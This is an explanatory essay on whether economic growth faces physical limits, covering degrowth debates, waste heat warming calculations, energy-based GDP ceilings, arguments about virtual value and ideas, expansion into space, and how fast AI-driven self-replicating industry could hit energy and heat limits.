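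The left is divided too. In *Outgrowing Degrowth*, the Spanish ecology writer Emilio Santiago Muíño (2026) wants ecological socialists to promise abundance within planetary boundaries, which he thinks advances in renewable energy and farming have made possible. He fears that poor and insecure people will not vote for a programme of scarcity. He also points out that degrowth's supporters disagree widely with one another. The anthropologist Jason Hickel wants a massive expansion of renewable energy, whereas Adrián Almazán and Luis González Reyes doubt that any large-scale industrial technology is really renewable and favour a return to the countryside.

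Hickel and Santiago therefore agree that solar panels should be built as fast as possible, but disagree about what rich countries should do with their other factories. The evidence supports Santiago on electricity, where clean supply now grows faster than demand. It supports him much less on farming. On materials it favours Hickel, since global extraction has risen almost every year and no government has a policy that would reverse the rise.

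## With clean energy, would heat still cap growth?

Even if people solved all of these problems, with clean sources supplying all their energy, farmers keeping nitrogen out of rivers and factories recycling their metals, they would still produce *waste heat*, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. A laptop's electricity warms the room, and a car's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air. No filter can catch this heat, and it can leave the Earth only as infrared radiation.

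In 1972, Meadows and colleagues reported that energy use in the Los Angeles basin already released heat equal to about 5% of the sunlight absorbed at the ground, and they projected 18% by 2000. That projection implied that heat release would grow 4.4% a year for 30 years. Total US energy use grew only about 1.3% a year over that time.

### How warm would it get?

People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. That is about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate yet.

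The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, worked out when it would. Any warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If S is the absorbed sunlight and H the waste heat, both in watts per square metre, the Earth's surface temperature in kelvin is roughly

T = ((S + H)/b)^(1/4) + 33,

where b is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the 33 degrees represent the greenhouse effect. The table applies this formula to energy use that starts at 20 TW and grows by 2.3% a year. Murphy chose this rate because it is close to the historical one and multiplies energy use by ten every century.

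| Years from now | Energy use (TW) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 1°C |
| 300 | 20,000 | 39 | 10°C |
| 400 | 200,000 | 390 | 70°C |

Water at the surface would boil soon after the time in the last row. Murphy doesn't expect this to happen, and uses the calculation to show that energy use on Earth must stop growing well before then.

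The table probably understates the warming because it holds the greenhouse effect fixed, whereas warmer air contains more water vapour, which traps more heat. After two centuries, the waste heat is about as strong as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air (3.9 watts per square metre), which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run. On that basis, each degree of warming lets the Earth shed about 670 TW of extra heat. A society that accepted one degree of warming from waste heat could use 33 times as much energy as people do now, a level it would reach in about 150 years at 2.3% growth.

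Waste heat does not accumulate the way carbon dioxide does, so constant energy use causes a constant level of warming, which would fade if people used less. This warming is also far weaker than the warming from fossil fuels' carbon dioxide. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2015 that the carbon dioxide from burning a fuel eventually traps more than 100,000 times as much heat as the burning itself released.

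Energy use grew by only 1.3% in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 350 years to rise a hundredfold. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that a planet whose energy use grows by about 1% a year becomes uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

### Sunlight, fusion and power from space

Sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway adds nothing to H. A solar panel turns some of it into electricity, which later becomes heat somewhere else. Wind, hydropower and wood also get their energy from recent sunshine. Nuclear fission and fusion release energy stored in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds to the Earth's heat. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* points out that even "cold" fusion would add heat. Satellites that collected solar power and beamed it down would too, because most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

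Solar panels can add some heat too. Pale desert sand reflects perhaps 35% of the sunlight that reaches it, and a dark panel about 10%, so a panel in the desert may add more heat than it delivers in electricity. A panel on a dark roof adds almost none. Today's nuclear power stations turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so they produce about three units of heat for every unit of electricity.

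An economy that ran entirely on sunlight would probably run short of land before heat became a problem. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses an estimate that renewable sources could supply between 23 and 114 TW, or roughly one to six times today's energy use. The range is wide because people may want the land for other things. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts the figure at 6,000 TW if panels covered all the land on Earth, which would leave none for farms or forests. At 2.3% growth, energy use would reach 114 TW in about 75 years and 6,000 TW in about 250, so a supply about 50 times larger would delay the limit by less than two centuries.

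### Dates for a ceiling on GDP

Hein and Rudelle turned these energy limits into limits on world output. They assumed that the economy would stop growing once the planet was 7°C warmer than before industrialization, because parts of the world would then sometimes be too hot and humid for people to survive. They think growth could well stop long before that. They subtracted greenhouse-gas warming from the 7°C and allotted the rest to waste heat.

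To link energy use to economic output, they used world data from 1960 to 2015 and found that output rose in proportion to energy use to the power 1.48, so each doubling of energy use went with a 2.8-fold rise in output. They assumed that this relationship would hold for centuries.

The table shows their four scenarios. Those with 5°C of greenhouse warming also use the low estimate for renewable energy, and those with 2°C use the high one. "New clean energy" means fusion or solar satellites on the largest scale the heat limit allows.

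| Greenhouse warming | New clean energy | Highest output, as a multiple of 2017 | Year reached at 1% growth | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | No | 1.3 | 2042 | 2030 | 2025 |
| 2°C | No | 14 | 2284 | 2151 | 2107 |
| 5°C | Yes | 1,784 | 2769 | 2395 | 2270 |
| 2°C | Yes | 7,003 | 2907 | 2464 | 2317 |

World output has grown by roughly 30% since 2017. In the first scenario, that growth is possible only because people still burn fossil fuels. A shortage of energy stops growth in the first two scenarios, and heat stops it in the last two. If the safe limit turned out to be 5°C instead of 7°C, warming from greenhouse gases would use up all of it in the third scenario and leave no room for heat from fusion.

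Hein and Rudelle also considered blocking some sunlight to allow for more waste heat. Space mirrors with a total mass of about ten million tonnes could block 2% of it. In the third scenario, this would triple the highest possible output, allowing about 55 more years of growth at 2% a year.

Their heat limit looks too high. In their model, a watt of waste heat causes less than half as much warming as climate scientists expect from a watt of extra greenhouse heating. If doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3°C, the standard estimate, the highest ceiling falls from about 7,000 to about 2,100 times 2017 output, and an economy growing 2% a year would reach it about 60 years sooner.

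The link between energy and output matters much more. Under their formula, output can't grow while energy use stays constant. But energy use rose and technology improved throughout those 55 years, so the data fit another explanation about as well. Output may rise in proportion to energy use, plus about 1% a year because people keep finding better uses for energy. Output would then still grow by about 1% a year after energy use stopped rising, and would multiply about sevenfold over the following two centuries.

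A single country's output can grow while its energy use falls. Britain uses over a quarter less energy than in 2000, though its economy has grown by more than a third. Part of the fall comes from importing goods that Britain used to make, which the world as a whole can't do. Hein and Rudelle concede that nothing fundamental prevents a complete separation of output from energy, but they see little sign of it worldwide.

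### A thousand times more from the same energy

If output grows by 2% a year and energy use stays constant, output per unit of energy has to rise tenfold in 116 years and a thousandfold in about 350. The world now uses about 6.6 megajoules for each dollar of output. After 350 years, each dollar of output could use only 6.6 kilojoules, enough to warm a cup of tea by about 6°C.

Better engineering can provide only part of this. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as old light bulbs, but their efficiency could only triple before reaching the theoretical limit for white light. He expects well under a tenfold improvement in most uses. Even if engineers managed a tenfold gain everywhere, the remaining hundredfold would have to come from people placing a higher value on what the same energy does for them.

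Some energy use is hard to avoid. A human body uses about 100 watts, so ten billion people need a terawatt of food energy, and farming and cooking take several times more. With a constant population, thousandfold growth would also raise average income from about $14,000 to $14 million a year, or $2,400 for every waking hour. A few people already have incomes like that, but they spend much of it on other people's labour and on things like private jets, which not everyone could do on a fixed supply of energy.

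### Could energy become almost free?

Murphy argues that an economy can't grow forever on constant energy. Suppose half of the economy is physical goods that can't grow any further, and the rest grows fast enough for total output to rise tenfold every century. Physical goods then make up 5% of output after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, although nobody can live without them. One person could afford to buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the price of essentials must level off at some share of income, and that growth in everything else then stops.

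The economist Noah Smith answered an earlier version of this argument on his blog, Noahpinion. He wrote that air is essential and finite, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to corner the market. Anyone who tried to buy up all the energy would drive up its price while buying and drive it down again while selling. This answers the concern that a single buyer could corner the energy market. The comparison with air is weaker, because people have far more air than they need, whereas in Murphy's example they are using all the energy they can get.

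A bigger problem with the last step is that physical goods shrink to 5% of spending only if their prices stay the same relative to everything else. If they become scarce, their prices should rise. Suppose an economy produces 50 units of physical goods and 50 of services, and services grow to 950 units. If physical goods become 19 times as expensive relative to services, people still spend half their money on them. Yet the economy has grown, because they have the same physical goods and 19 times as many services. Statisticians who update their price weights every year would record a rise in real output of about 4.4 times. Essentials can therefore keep a large share of spending forever without ending growth.

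Growth fades only if that share keeps rising towards 100%, which happens when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. Markandya and Pedroso-Galinato estimated σ at 0.48 for energy, so Murphy may be right that growth would fade, even though his argument doesn't prove it.

### Value, quality and ideas

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2009), "Economics is about value, not matter." He thought virtual reality could let everybody preside over a simulated utopia, and that a shortage of atoms would not matter if people accepted virtual goods in place of real ones. Murphy objected that many people would prefer real flowers and real rain. Smith replied that a few holdouts don't prevent growth, because average income still rises if everyone else's virtual life keeps improving.

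Virtual goods still need computers, which use energy, but the energy efficiency of computing has much more room to improve than that of motors or lamps. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips use many thousands of times as much. The room for improvement is still finite. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer would reach its physical limits in about 250 years if computing power kept doubling every two years.

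Growth can also come from quality. A dose of one of the main Covid vaccines contains 30 micrograms of active ingredient, and its value lies in the order of the molecules. A better vaccine needn't weigh more or take more energy to make. Murphy accepted in his earlier piece that people could keep improving their quality of life in an economy with constant energy use, but he preferred to call this "development". Smith took this to mean that Murphy had conceded the argument, since economists count such improvements as growth. In practice they count only improvements reflected in prices, so a better novel sold at the same price may add nothing to GDP.

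Another reply builds on the work on ideas that later won Paul Romer a Nobel prize. He stressed that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. People can also combine old ideas into new ones, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of ideas. From 100 ingredients a cook can choose 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three, and about 10³⁰ sets of any size. In 1998 Martin Weitzman built a growth model on this principle. He concluded that the supply of possible ideas would be practically endless, so growth might be limited instead by people's ability to turn them into useful ones.

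Even if the number of possible combinations is vast, few may be useful, just as most random sets of ingredients make a bad meal. Useful ones also seem to be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So new ideas can raise output without more energy, but it doesn't follow that output can grow at 2% a year for ever.

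Smith expects growth to end for a different reason: people may eventually have all they want, or change their desires until they do. Smith adds that economists who talk about long-run growth mean decades, so a limit centuries away doesn't contradict their models.

### Ten thousand years of growth

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that growth can't continue at today's rate for ten thousand years, and his argument applies even if value isn't tied to energy. His calculation, quoted in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), assumes that the economy doubles about every 15 years, which would make it 10²⁰⁰ times larger after ten thousand years. The galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

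Caplan answered by imagining one person in a perfect virtual reality machine that grants every wish. If that person is infinitely better off than anyone today, the number of atoms does not limit growth.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made Hanson's argument with a slower growth rate. He calculated that 2% annual growth for 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large, which is more than one of today's world economies for every atom in our galaxy.

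In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky then responded to the reply that value doesn't require matter. He granted that one person could in theory have an experience worth 10⁷¹ times today's yearly world output. But he argued that someone who valued the experience that much, and didn't mind risk, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If every atom in the galaxy were a person and took this gamble, they would probably all die.

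Karnofsky also imagined as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second was worth as much as the world's current yearly output. He calculated that 2% growth would reach that total value in 9,150 years. He used ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this shortens the time by only 116 years.

This is a strong argument against 2% growth for ten thousand years, though Karnofsky doesn't claim it is a proof. Caplan's example shows that no law of physics sets a price on an experience, but Karnofsky shows how strange people's preferences would have to become for such growth to continue. Hanson's claim in *The Age of Em*, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, covers only "human-like psychologies". The argument also has little bearing on the next few centuries, since 2% growth for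 300 years would make the economy about 380 times as large, far below any limit set by the number of atoms.

### Growing into space

People could escape the heat limit by using energy away from the Earth. Hein and Rudelle stress that the work would have to happen there too, because energy beamed back would still become heat on Earth. Satellite services already do this on a tiny scale. If the Earth's economy stopped growing and the total economy kept growing by 1% a year, the part in space would be larger than the part on Earth after 70 years. Building it would be expensive, and one proposal they cite needed an investment equal to 30% of world output in 2000.

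The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. Murphy estimates that energy use growing 2.3% a year would still match the Sun's whole output in 1,300 years, and the output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect that energy in time.

The speed of light sets the limit. Suppose people spread out in every direction at that speed, c, and find matter and energy evenly spread through space. After t years they can use whatever lies within

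V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

If settlers expanded through space at the speed of light, their resources would grow with the cube of time, so the yearly growth rate would be 3/t. It would fall to 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. Resources would keep growing, but they would eventually fall behind growth at any constant percentage. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* reaches the same conclusion from the geometry of expansion. The real limit is tighter, because spacecraft are slower than light and the galaxy is a flat disc. Once settlers reach its upper and lower edges, resources grow only with the square of time.

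Better use of each resource could raise growth above 3/t, but this has limits too. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk cites a calculation by physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that computing power could not keep doubling every two years for more than 600 years, even for a civilisation that expanded at the speed of light.

### If machines build machines

These dates all assume growth of a few per cent a year. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could make growth far faster by replacing human workers with robots that build more robots. Binder calculated how quickly physical capital could reproduce itself if labour were free, and found that the economy would double roughly every year, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder.

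Energy is one limit on the speed of this kind of growth. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy that went into it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than about a tenth a day, even if nothing else uses energy. Binder estimates that a solar power system built with current methods takes 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it. Thin plastic panels that last only a year could cut this to about ten days, even with batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Allowing for the factories and delays, he finds that such a system could double in ten days to a month, though industries such as chipmaking might take longer.

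Davidson and Hadshar also expect energy rather than raw materials to limit how many robots the Earth can hold. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 10,000 TW, could run 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used as much power as a human body. At the yield of Binder's panels, generating that much power would take panels covering about 1.7 times the Earth's land area, so many would have to float on the sea.

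DSHR's Blog (2026) describes work by Nachtrieb and Smith, who apply the limit set by waste heat, which they call the "Kelvin Limit", to data centres. They project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. The limit is still a long way off, since doubling today's electricity supply would add less than 0.01 watts of heat per square metre.

But if the economy and its energy use both doubled every year, it would take just over eight years to need the 6,000 TW that solar panels on all the world's land could supply. If the energy came from fusion instead, waste heat would cause more than one degree of warming after about five years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the room for more solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times today's energy use, and estimates that collecting sunlight in space would allow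 a further billionfold increase. Yearly doubling would use up the room on Earth in under 12 years and the further increase from space in another 30.
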